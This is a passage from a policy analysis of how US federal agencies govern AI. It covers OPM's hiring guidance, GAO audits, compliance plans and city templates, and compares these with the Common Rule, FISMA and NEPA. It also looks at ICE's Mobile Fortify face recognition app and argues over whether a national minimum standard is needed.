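OPM's conditions could raise standards at an agency that had exempted its tool simply because a person signs off. But Starr complained that agencies were applying the full safeguards too often, so the memo will probably mainly reduce their use.

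Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can greatly influence an outcome without being subject to the minimum practices. He found the advice on evaluating applicants the most striking example, since an AI's summaries and recommendations will logically strongly affect who gets the job. He also pointed out that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, and OPM agrees.

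OPM and its critics could both be right about the definition and still disagree about what officials will do. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each file, which takes 50 hours in all. If an AI summarizes each file and cites the lines it relied on, the official might check those lines in three minutes per file and finish in 15 hours. That would catch qualifications the AI had invented but rarely ones it had missed, because the official would have no reason to look at the rest of the file. The official could read every file in full, as OPM's conditions seem to require, but then the AI would save little time.

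An agency could test how independent the reviews are by having officials judge a random sample of files without the summary and comparing the results. OPM does not ask agencies to make this comparison or to publish the results of their quality checks. Its memo cites no evidence on how often officials catch an AI's mistakes.

OPM does not mention the résumé screening tool that ICE had retired a month earlier. According to FedScoop, NBC News reported that an error in an AI screening tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but it is unclear whether this was the same tool. ICE's reasons for retiring its tool could have been the most relevant evidence available to OPM.

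The reading will probably spread quickly now, because OPM's memo includes model wording that an official can adapt for a determination, and adopting it takes almost no effort. It has most of the features that help a practice spread, except proof that it works. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but OPM's views are only advice, and M-25-21 prevails wherever the two conflict. OPM's influence here is closest to a mild form of coercion, since it is pushing a choice without requiring it.

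### Frameworks, forms and meetings

Voluntary frameworks have spread more widely than any tested control. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in January 2023. It describes the qualities of a trustworthy AI system and how an organization can think about risk. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that the 12 agencies audited were using NIST's framework and its 2024 supplement on generative AI. Two, OPM and the Energy Department, also used GAO's own framework.

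Such frameworks give agencies a common vocabulary and list of questions, but leave them to decide how many errors to accept and which controls to use. GAO recorded that agencies used these documents, but not whether their systems made fewer mistakes as a result.

GAO also found that all 12 agencies share one safeguard, some kind of limit on employees' use of generative AI. GSA and Homeland Security allowed commercial tools only with public information, and VA prohibited employees from putting sensitive data into public web services. Keeping sensitive data out of these tools is probably sensible, but agencies did not need to learn this from one another. They already had a legal duty to protect such data, and the danger of pasting private records into a chatbot was obvious. GAO does not report how often employees break these rules.

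The exchanges between agencies that GAO described were mostly about using AI:

- GSA, Energy, the National Science Foundation and the government's ocean and weather agency were working on a way to identify and share AI resources.
- The Interior Department and the Forest Service were exploring AI for managing wildfires.
- GSA had held a competition on improving government websites with generative AI.

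VA officials told GAO that privacy policy can prohibit them from sharing information with other agencies, which makes it harder to work together on the risks. This is an obstacle when the evidence of a failure is in patients' records, but it should matter less for totals, such as how many alerts turned out to be wrong.

The Chief AI Officer Council ought to be the main channel for sharing safeguards because its job includes promoting shared templates, but it does not seem to have published one for impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. MeriTalk reports that the White House's AI action plan made the Council the primary venue for agencies to work together on "AI adoption". According to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), the Biden administration set up the Council to coordinate governance, whereas the Trump administration concentrates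 on speeding up adoption.

The Council could share tools such as the Labor Department's impact assessment form with other agencies. The department did not mention the form in its 2024 compliance plan but described it in detail in 2025. FedScoop reports that the department keeps the forms in what it calls a "secure repository", and Langevin found that the assessment does not appear to be public. Another agency would have to ask for it, and there is no public sign that any has.

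### What the compliance plans have in common

Every agency that uses AI must publish a compliance plan, so agencies can easily see how others have designed their safeguards. OMB said it would provide a template, which makes some shared wording inevitable. The comparison below uses FedScoop's review of about 20 plans from 2025 and Langevin's closer look at four.

| Agency | Wording or approach it shares | Its own design |
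|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Follows OMB's rules on waivers, down to the phrase "system-specific and context-specific risk assessment" | A risk management framework, which it had promised in its 2024 plan |
| Labor | Expects to grant no waivers, like the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | The impact assessment form, which assigns a risk category |
| Energy | Repeats its own 2024 complaints about data and computing in almost the same words | A working group on high-impact AI and a checklist for classifying uses |

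The shared wording comes from OMB or from an agency's own earlier plan. The three designs in the last column do a similar job in different ways, which is the kind of variation that defenders of decentralization hope for. But FedScoop does not report that any of these agencies compared its method with another's, or that any plan cited another agency's results as the reason for a safeguard.

GSA's products are what agencies openly take from one another. At least seven of the plans mention GSA, its USAi platform or the deals it negotiated with AI companies, some of which offered their models to agencies for a dollar or less. Labor planned to use those deals, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission planned to rely on sources that GSA had vetted. Agencies may gain some safeguards this way, since GSA checks products before offering them. But they chose the products because they were cheap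 and easy to get, not because GSA had shown that people were safer with them.

In its 2024 inventory, CBP gave the same statement for every use that affected rights or safety and had no extension, saying that it had tested the system and had identified and mitigated the risks. Just Security reports that these entries made up a third of all the deployed uses of this kind at Homeland Security. CBP added that details might be sensitive for law enforcement. The same text spread across the entries without any information about the tests, so nobody outside CBP could have learned from them, even if the testing was thorough.

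### Cities and states

Local governments have shared safeguards more actively than federal agencies have. In November 2023 the city of San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition, which writes AI policies and forms that other governments can adapt. By August 2025 it included more than 850 public agencies and 2,500 individual members. Members had used its templates to write policies and had shared over 100 purchasing contracts and 50 uses of AI.

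The templates are easy to copy. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) has blanks for the agency's name and its officials' titles. One passage commits the agency to try to involve the public in reviewing high-risk AI. An earlier version from the City of San José has the same passage word for word.

Another template, the AI FactSheet, is a form vendors use to give a government the technical details of a product before it buys. A small town on its own has little power to make a large vendor fill it in. If hundreds of governments request the same form, a vendor has more reason to complete it and can reuse the answers. Sharing the form is therefore useful even without evidence from a trial.

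The coalition deliberately aligned these templates with President Biden's executive order on AI, OMB's draft memorandum and NIST's framework, according to the City of San José. Because OMB's memorandum was still a draft, no federal agency had yet put its safeguards into practice, and nobody could have known how well they worked. OMB later finalized the memorandum and has since replaced it, but a city that wrote its policy from the templates has no duty to change that policy to match.

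The coalition's figures cover members, contracts and documents, but not how many cities turned down a product because of what a vendor wrote on a FactSheet, or whether residents complained less about AI. The templates seem to have spread because governments trusted the coalition and had little time to write their own, which is closer to imitation than to learning.

AI use case inventories have spread to state and city governments. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (2025) names Vermont and West Virginia among the states that require one. Governors in Alabama, California and Mississippi required them by executive order, New York City and San Francisco passed ordinances, and San José made its list voluntarily. These states vote very differently, so inventories have not followed the partisan pattern of most recent state laws. One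 reason may be that Trump ordered the first federal inventories and Biden expanded them, so neither party sees the idea as belonging to the other.

The list of places does not show who copied whom. The federal order of 2020 is an obvious model, but a governor could also decide independently that a state should know what AI it uses. The success of the federal inventories cannot be why states chose them, because GAO had found most of those it reviewed incomplete or inaccurate. A state that had learned from this would have defined AI clearly and assigned someone to check the entries. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing the state rules with the federal ones.

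### Has any agency acted on another's result?

There is no known case of a federal agency adopting or dropping an AI safeguard because of another agency's documented result.

A review of ICE's Hurricane Score under Biden comes closest to showing one agency learning from another. Eric Hysen, then Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer, found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias. After more testing, his team concluded that the score showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing, according to Just Security. Hysen published an account that other agencies could have read, but ICE changed its practice because a senior official in its own department had looked into it, not because of another agency's experience. The review focused on bias and did not settle whether the score wrongly rated people as likely to disappear.

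The public record could easily miss such cases. OMB's inventory form has no question about where a safeguard came from or why an agency changed it. Agencies have to publish compliance plans only every two years, and in autumn 2025 FedScoop could find neither a plan nor an AI strategy from nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. Officials also talk in settings that leave few public records, such as Council meetings and GSA's AI Community of Practice for federal employees. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) complained in April that inconsistent reporting and missing details made it hard to assess the effects of federal AI.

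The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that agencies do not learn from each other informally. An official may well have phoned a colleague at another agency, heard that a form was useless and quietly dropped it. The lack of a case is better evidence that agencies are not learning from each other in an organized way, because that would involve published trials, or determinations that cite another agency's error rate. Such evidence was most likely to appear in hiring, and OPM had talked to agencies about their use of AI before it wrote its memo. OPM passed on their concerns but no results from any of them.

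## Earlier safeguards that agencies designed for themselves

Agencies have had common rules for risky AI for less than three years, which may be too short for learning to show. Other safeguards have a longer record. Agencies once wrote most of their own rules for research on people, computer security and environmental review of their projects. Common rules later took away some of that freedom. In 2025 the White House withdrew the common rules for environmental review, and agencies are again writing their own.

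### Research on people

In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had watched hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without treating them. Congress then created a national commission on research ethics, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out basic principles. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their regulations in 1981 and made them as compatible as their separate laws allowed. Under these rules a review board must approve a study in advance, and participants must normally give informed consent.

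Other agencies also paid for research on people, under their own rules. A presidential commission examined how adequate and uniform those rules were, and wanted every agency to adopt the HHS regulations as a common core. HHS published the commission's report in the Federal Register (1982).

The agencies took nine years to agree on a common policy. A committee of agency representatives began work on it in May 1982 (Federal Register, 1986). The agencies proposed a common text in November 1988 and issued it in June 1991 (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 1991). Fifteen departments and agencies each put this text, the Common Rule, into their own regulations. The FDA kept separate regulations but amended them to conform (FDA, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, 1991). In practice the Common Rule is a minimum, since HHS also kept extra protections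 for pregnant women, prisoners and children, and the Education Department later adopted the ones for children.

In this case, other agencies adopted HHS's safeguards, probably because HHS paid for much of the research and had already built its rules on the Belmont Report. No one had compared HHS's rules with another agency's in a trial.

Uniformity let a university with grants from several agencies run one review process, and it gave volunteers the same basic rights whichever agency paid for the study. But the agencies found the shared text very hard to change. In 2000, HHS renamed the office that oversees the rule. The agencies had to issue a joint amendment just to insert the new name, which they did in 2005, as the Federal Register's *Protection of human subjects; Federal policy* records.

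The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* reports that the Common Rule barely changed from 1991 until its 2017 revision. During that time, researchers began to work with stored tissue samples and large collections of personal data, which the rule's drafters had hardly considered. In 2011, HHS asked the public for ideas on revising the rule. The agencies published the revised text on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, and planned for it to take effect a year later, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). They then postponed the main compliance date to January 2019, more than seven years after HHS's request.

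The common text also brought little evidence about what protects people. In 2023, Congress's auditors were still recommending that HHS look for ways to measure how effective review boards are. Because nearly every agency followed the same rule, researchers had few differences between agencies to study.

### Information security

Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA), each agency runs its own security program. NIST writes common standards, the agency chooses and operates the controls for its systems, and OMB oversees the result. M-25-21 divides the work on AI in much the same way, but it has no equivalent of FISMA's requirement that an inspector general or outside auditor evaluate each agency's program every year.

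These evaluators answer the same questions at every agency. *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and the inspectors general's joint council (CIGIE), lists the questions for that year. Evaluators rate each item on a five-level scale, and level 4 normally counts as effective. Officials can therefore compare agencies with one another and over time, which nobody can do with AI safeguards.

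| Fiscal years | Agencies | Share with an effective program | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 23 large civilian agencies | 22–30% in each year | GAO |
| 2021 | The same 23 | 22% (5 agencies) | FEDweek, from GAO |
| 2022 | The same 23 | 35% (8 agencies) | FEDweek, from GAO |
| 2020–2023 | All agencies, large and small | about 60% throughout | CIGIE |

The complaints predate the table. In 2015 GAO found persistent information security weaknesses at 24 agencies, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Persistent Weaknesses In Information Security Practices At 24 Agencies*. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* lists poor management accountability and gaps in standards and quality control among the causes of later problems.

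Large agencies did not improve quickly, which suggests they were not copying the best programs, even though the ratings showed whom to copy. MeriTalk reports that the number of large agencies with an effective program was only about four percent higher in 2023 than in 2020. There was some progress below that threshold. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) found that average maturity had risen in every area except "identify", which covers knowing one's own systems, suppliers and risks. Officials at all 24 large agencies also told GAO that the law had helped them improve, 14 of them to a great extent, though they were judging their own work.

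According to MeriTalk, the rate of effective programs was about 45 percent higher among small agencies than among large ones. This suggests that protection does not simply increase with staff numbers, although small agencies also have fewer and simpler systems to defend.

The ratings are also limited because they describe how well an agency manages security, not how often attackers get in. Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the questions are not useful. An agency can also earn a good rating shortly before it loses the people who earned it. USAID Office of Inspector General's *FISMA* concluded that the foreign aid agency had run an effective program until 14 April 2025, despite some concerns, while the administration was closing the agency down. More encouragingly, EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization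 Act* (2026) gave the agency level 4 on 19 of 25 questions for fiscal 2025.

Central oversight was also unsteady. GAO found that OMB had cut the number of agencies in its cybersecurity reviews from 24 to three within two fiscal years, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Binding directives and shared cloud approvals

Congress centralized part of the work in 2014, when it let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies. In 2015 the department ordered them to repair critical flaws in internet-connected systems within 30 days. It scanned those systems itself, so it did not have to rely on agencies' own reports. Congress's auditors reported in 2020 that agencies had fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time over roughly the first four years. This figure counts repairs, unlike a FISMA rating, which is a judgment about management.

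With a single deadline, an agency may have to fix a flaw that matters little on its systems before one that matters more. In 2021, Homeland Security began ordering agencies to repair the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, since attackers use only a small share of known flaws. The department could make that change without asking fourteen others to publish it, and it took less time than the Common Rule agencies needed to change a name.

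The other shared measure is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB created in 2011. Before that, a cloud company could face a separate security review at every agency it sold to. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor checks the service against a standard set of controls, one agency approves it, and others can reuse the assessment when they decide whether to accept the risk. The number of authorizations at 24 large agencies rose from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019, but 15 of the 24 told Congress's auditors that they did not always use the program. In 2022 Congress wrote the program into law and told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

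FedRAMP partly avoids the free riding that discourages agencies from testing AI safeguards, because the vendor bears much of the cost and gets access to many customers in return. But the process is slow and expensive. Vendors have complained about this for years, and it is hardest on small companies. GSA began redesigning the process in 2025 to make it faster.

An agency also learns less from a reusable file about an AI tool than from one about a cloud service. Encryption works the same way at the housing department and the disaster agency, but whether a score misleads caseworkers depends partly on the caseworkers, who differ between agencies.

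### Environmental review under common rules

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes agencies study the environmental effects of major actions, such as building a highway or licensing a mine, before they decide. An agency writes an environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects, and a shorter assessment if it is unsure. It can skip both for types of action it has listed as "categorical exclusions" because they normally do little harm.

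At first the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small White House office, gave agencies only guidelines. Some agencies treated these as optional, and by 1978 there were more than seventy sets of agency regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Implementation of Procedural Provisions; Final Regulations* (1978) lists some of the names that agencies had given to roughly the same short assessment:

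- "survey" (Army Corps of Engineers)
- "environmental analysis" (Forest Service)
- "environmental analysis report" (Interior)
- "normal or special clearance" (housing department)
- "marginal impact statement" (health, education and welfare department)

In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to write binding regulations. CEQ sought the views of almost 12,000 organizations, officials and individuals, met with every agency, and finished in eighteen months. Witnesses agreed so widely that an oil industry spokesman adopted the testimony of the Sierra Club's president.

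This is the best example in the three histories of agencies inventing something that others later used. Most major agencies already required the short assessment, which the old guidelines left optional, and many agencies already kept a public record of the final decision, which the guidelines did not mention. CEQ made both compulsory in some form. It seems to have chosen them because agencies and witnesses found them useful, since it cites no comparison of decisions made with and without them.

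The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also ended one way agencies might have kept learning and rejected another. It abolished the reports that agencies had sent it on their experience with the guidelines. In its *Proposed Regulations for Implementing Procedural Provisions* (1978), it turned down a national data bank that would have stored findings from impact statements for use in later ones. Many people had liked the idea, but CEQ concluded that most environmental information applies only to a given place or activity, so the benefits would not justify the cost.

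The Congressional Research Service explains that the 1978 rules combined a uniform minimum standard with procedures that each agency wrote for its own laws and programs. CEQ barely changed the rules for four decades, but they changed quickly once presidents began to disagree about them. The first Trump administration rewrote them in 2020, and *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) describes how the Biden administration reversed those changes in 2022 and 2024. When one White House office can impose a rule on every agency, the next president can undo it for all of them.

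### Environmental review since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that it had no authority of its own to bind other agencies and removed its regulations, effective April 2025. It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), after receiving about 108,000 comments, of which about 457 were unique.

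The arguments in those comments closely resemble the ones about AI safeguards. Supporters wrote that agencies know their programs best and that a single process does not suit them all. Opponents expected confusion, lawsuits and weaker protection. States said their staff would have to learn a different set of rules for each federal agency. Small businesses mostly liked the change but worried about what individual agencies would put in place of the old rules. CEQ called the predicted harms speculative and promised to review agencies' procedures for consistency.

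In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) sent agencies a model text. The published version, *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, warns them not to treat any part of it as mandatory. Agencies still quickly adopted many of its provisions, with some differences, according to *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Martin and Perls (2025) found in *Decoding Agencies’ New NEPA Procedures* that several agencies had followed the template closely.

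Legal Planet's *Shortchanging the Environment While Making NEPA More Chaotic* (2025) compared the departments of Defense, Energy and Transportation. In the same week, all three adopted the same passage, under which effects "should generally not be considered if they are remote in time", distant, or the result of a long chain of causes. Martin and Perls argue that this passage is narrower than the Supreme Court's reading of NEPA. In May 2025 the Court held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, but it accepted that NEPA may cover a project's own later or distant effects.

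On public comment, the same three departments went different ways.

| Department | Impact statement, after the opening notice | Shorter assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Further public input at some point, but not necessarily on the draft | No mention of public comment |
| Energy | Optional | Optional |
| Transportation | Publishing the draft and taking comments on it are optional, unless another law requires them | As much public input as "practicable" |

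Legal Planet described the variations as having "little rhyme or reason." That may be a bit harsh, since the Transportation Department leaves some matters to its branches, which oversee things as different as airports and railways. But it is hard to see what in the Energy Department's mission would justify giving its neighbors less chance to comment than the Defense Department's neighbors get. Most of the variations look like fragmentation, because they don't seem to follow from differences in risk or mission.

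The new procedures also differ in legal force. Harvard EELP's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* reports that Energy and Interior moved most of their procedures out of regulations and into guidance, which is easier to change, and that Energy reserved the right to depart from its own procedures case by case. Agriculture kept binding regulations but merged seven sets into one, cutting their volume by 66 percent, according to RFD-TV's *USDA Finalizes Historic Regulatory Reform in National Environmental Policy Act Final Rule* (2026). Agriculture was therefore standardizing its procedures internally while procedures across the government diverged. Revisions are continuing, and *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026) reports that EPA proposed what it calls "minor changes" in June.

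Lawsuits followed within months. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) alleges that Interior, without notice or explanation, dropped its duties to consult the public. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker* records that environmental groups sued Agriculture on similar grounds in January 2026. In February a judge linked the Interior case to related litigation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. These suits challenge what each department removed and how it did so, not the differences between departments.

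Legal Planet expects the differences between agencies' procedures to cause trouble as well. Opponents of a project could point out that another agency would have handled it differently, and two agencies with power over the same project may have incompatible procedures. It also expects courts to give no special weight to an agency's reading of a law that many agencies apply. Agencies are in a stronger position on factual questions, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies' choices about which effects to study.

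In June 2025, CEQ launched a public database of every agency's categorical exclusions. Under its April 2026 guidance, described by Harvard EELP, an agency can adopt another's exclusion from the database without consulting CEQ. The earlier guidance required an agency that relied on past reviews to monitor finished projects and check whether the reviews' predictions had come true. The new guidance lets it rely on the reviews alone. An exclusion can therefore spread from agency to agency without anyone confirming that the actions it covers do little harm. Similarly, agencies' reasons for exempting an AI tool have spread more widely than evidence about its safeguards.

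It is too early to say whether the new procedures lead to better or worse decisions. Agencies wrote most of them in mid-2025, and a full impact statement can take two years.

### The three cases side by side

| | Research on people | Information security | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the safeguards | Each agency, with HHS's rules the most influential | Each agency, using NIST standards | Each agency until 1978 and again since 2025 |
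| How much they differed | Enough for a presidential commission to ask for a common core | In most years fewer than a third of large civilian agencies had effective programs | More than seventy sets of rules by 1978; different rights to comment now |
| Whether better versions spread | HHS's text did, after nine years of negotiation | Slowly, despite public ratings | Some common steps did, when CEQ required them |
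| What the government centralized | The core text, in 1991 | Urgent repairs and cloud approvals | The basic procedure, from 1978 to 2025 |
| What that cost | A text that hardly changed for 26 years | Uniform deadlines; slow and expensive approvals | Repeated rewriting once presidents disagreed |

Agencies do not seem to have compared measured results and copied the best-performing safeguard in any of the three cases. Good practices did reach other agencies, but central officials or a committee of all the agencies had to pick them out. This counts against the premise that agencies will adopt what worked elsewhere without prompting. The security ratings are especially discouraging because they gave agencies a shared yearly measurement, which AI safeguards lack, and this did not bring rapid improvement on its own.

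Environmental review is the earlier safeguard that most closely resembles AI oversight. Both require an agency to write an assessment before it acts, but let the agency decide whether the requirement applies. Officials argue about what counts as a "principal basis" in AI oversight and as "major" or "significant" in environmental review. CEQ's template encourages agencies to set a dollar amount below which they presume a project is not major. Under both systems, an agency that wants to save effort has an incentive to decide that no assessment is required.

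### Where the comparison fails

The Common Rule took nine years to write and more than five to revise. Vendors replace AI models within months, so a rule that detailed and slow to change would be out of date most of the time. OMB has the opposite problem, since it replaced its first AI memorandum after only about a year. Homeland Security's directives are a better model for speed, but they cover a narrow matter that a scanner can check.

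The safeguards also differ in how much agencies disclose. An agency has to publish its final impact statement, and opponents can challenge it in court. Security staff hide the details of their systems' weaknesses for good reason, but an outsider still inspects the program and publishes a rating. A law enforcement agency that uses AI may reveal neither the details nor any outside judgment of them, and anyone the tool harms cannot enforce M-25-21.

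People also notice harm more easily in the older cases. Most volunteers know they are in a study, although the men at Tuskegee did not know what the study was. Neighbors can see a new mine, and a stolen database often turns up eventually. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty score gets a rejection letter that may look like any other, so complaints and lawsuits will uncover fewer AI failures than environmental ones.

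For an agency that looks for them, though, AI errors can be easier to count than the effects of a dam, which may take decades to appear and depend on the river. A second caseworker can recheck a rejected application the next day, and an agency elsewhere that uses the same vendor's tool can recheck its own files. CEQ rejected a shared data bank in 1978 on the grounds that findings from one place have little bearing on another, but that reason is much weaker for AI errors.

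## Protecting people while agencies learn

By the time an agency rechecks its files and finds a wrongful decision, the decision has already harmed someone. The fifth premise in the argument for decentralization is that people have adequate protection while agencies learn. Brandeis assumed that a state's experiment would not put anyone outside the state at risk. For an AI safeguard, it also matters who bears the risk, whether they can avoid it, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

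### Mobile Fortify and an office assistant

ICE agents use Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity papers with a phone, and CBP's models return possible matches. Agents began using it on 20 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*, seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. OMB requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, but it also gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place. ICE used the app for eight months of that year without finishing any of the safeguards, including agent training.

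404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on a CBP official's testimony, that the app gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman in Oregon in 2025. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer about someone's immigration status, which agents should trust over a birth certificate. An agent who believes this has little reason to look for evidence that the app is wrong.

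A lawsuit alleges that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. ICE's inventory entry gives no error rate. Over 100,000 scans, wrong names would affect about 100 people if the error rate were one in 1,000, and about 1,000 people if it were one in 100.

The people agents scan have little chance to avoid it. US citizens can decline CBP's face matching when they enter or leave the country, and CBP deletes the photos of those who agree once it has verified their identity. Mobile Fortify has no such limits. In its own privacy screening, the department acknowledges that agents collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*.

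Some of the harm would last even if ICE corrected its mistake the same day. Illinois alleges that the department keeps all biometric data collected with the app for 15 years, including data from citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), from the privacy group's lawsuit, alleges that the department's main targeting system, which agents can also search by face, keeps information for 75 years if the department considers someone a match to a watchlist. A wrong match from a face search could therefore affect a person for the rest of their life.

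The risk has also spread beyond the agency. Until December 2025, CBP offered a similar app to state and local police who work with ICE, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE now plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to a face-matching app. Brandeis's condition therefore fails, because people elsewhere bear the risk of one agency's unfinished safeguards.

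An office assistant is very different. The table compares Mobile Fortify with Microsoft Copilot, the assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| | Mobile Fortify | Copilot in ordinary office work |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually bears an error | The person scanned | The employee who asked for help |
| Can they avoid it? | Hardly | Yes, by doing the work without it |
| Will they notice? | Perhaps only when agents detain them | Often, when they read the draft |
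| Can anyone undo it? | Release ends a detention, but the lost time and the record remain | The employee deletes the draft |

Ten laboratories could each write a different policy on office assistants, and the worst policy would probably do little harm. This is the kind of trial Brandeis had in mind. But the harm depends on how people use the tool. If a manager pasted Copilot's summary of someone's performance into a dismissal letter, the employee would suffer for any error in it and might never learn where the error came from. M-25-21 sensibly classifies uses instead of products for this reason.

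WISeR, a Medicare program that Langevin discusses, falls between these two cases. It is meant to test whether technologies such as AI can help Medicare decide faster, before patients receive certain treatments, whether to pay for them. Unlike Mobile Fortify, it is a deliberate trial with a stated question. But a patient whom the system wrongly flags could win an appeal and still be sicker because of the delay.

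### When an agency's own safeguards fail

The case for a national floor is strongest where people cannot avoid a risk and nobody can fully reverse the harm. Agencies could still try different safeguards, as long as none were weaker than the floor. Defenders of decentralization might reply that agencies can set such limits for themselves.

The Department of Homeland Security's privacy policy for mobile apps required a full privacy impact assessment for apps that collect sensitive data such as faces and locations. Officials deployed ICE's Mobile Fortify app after only a shorter screening, which was meant to determine whether a full assessment was necessary. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) complained that ICE had never assessed the app specifically. In 2023 the department also issued a directive that required bias testing of face recognition, but Illinois alleges that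 the department later rolled it back.

Those bias tests help show who bears the risk. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the harm falls unevenly by race. Face recognition has often made more errors with darker-skinned people, but researchers would need this app's error rates for different groups to check the claim. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such differences, but M-25-21 does not.

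A local police case shows a similar weakness. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested a man for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year because he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads, but the detective did not properly verify the match.

In November 2026 a federal judge let a man's suit over his arrest proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. No White House memorandum can lower this minimum protection. But it helped the man only after he had been in jail, and the ruling is an early one by a single trial court about a local detective. Federal officers are generally harder to sue for damages.

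Lawsuits against whole agencies are slow too. Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations there. As of 1 November, the judge had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). A minimum standard that applies before an agency deploys a tool could protect people while such cases are pending.

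### What a floor costs in learning

A minimum safeguard makes some trials harder. If OMB required a second caseworker to review every rejection, no agency could leave out the review to see how much it helps. Agencies could still compare two kinds of review, but the differences between them would probably be smaller.

Suppose the required review cuts wrongful decisions from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an agency wants to know whether hiding the AI's score from the reviewer would cut them to 0.5 percent. Testing this takes about 4,700 cases in each group, by the formula used earlier, compared with about 2,300 for the original trial of the review. An agency that decides 400 applications a month would need almost two years for the new trial, instead of one.

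That delay seems justified for Mobile Fortify, since the alternative is to leave people unprotected so that researchers have a comparison. It would not be justified for an office assistant. This difference supports keeping a floor but applying it only to serious and hard-to-reverse harms.

A minimum standard could also lock in the wrong practice. M-25-21 requires human oversight, for example, but OMB cites no evidence of how many mistakes reviewers catch. If reviewers mostly approve what the AI suggests, every agency would be using a safeguard that does little, and the problem would be hard to detect because there would be no agency without the safeguard to compare against.

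OMB could reduce this danger by requiring practices that are useful whatever later trials show, such as telling people about the AI, giving them a way to challenge the decision, and counting errors. Notice and appeals would also produce some of the information trials need. OMB could also let an agency replace a required practice once it has shown that its own works at least as well. M-25-21 doesn't include this option, and neither of its grounds for a waiver covers it.

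### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Agencies may also treat a minimum standard as all they have to do. Similarly, cities were less likely to pass their own smoking laws once their state had one, even if they were free to go further.

In M-25-21, OMB calls the minimum practices an "initial baseline" and encourages agencies to develop their own. But it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and to write AI risk policies with the "minimum number of requirements necessary". Officials therefore have to justify proposing a stronger safeguard, but not keeping to the baseline.

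Still, some agencies do more than the minimum. NASA reported completing an impact assessment for every AI use, although M-25-21 requires one only for high-impact uses. A minimum that agencies treat as a maximum still helps people whose agency would otherwise have done less. It is a net loss only if it discourages enough agencies that would have done more.

### Whether agencies kept the older protections

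The recent record most clearly shows one weakness of government-wide minimum protections, which is that a single memorandum can reduce them at every agency. When OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, it ended every agency's duty to tell people about AI that affected their rights and to offer an opt-out where practicable, though agencies could keep both protections.

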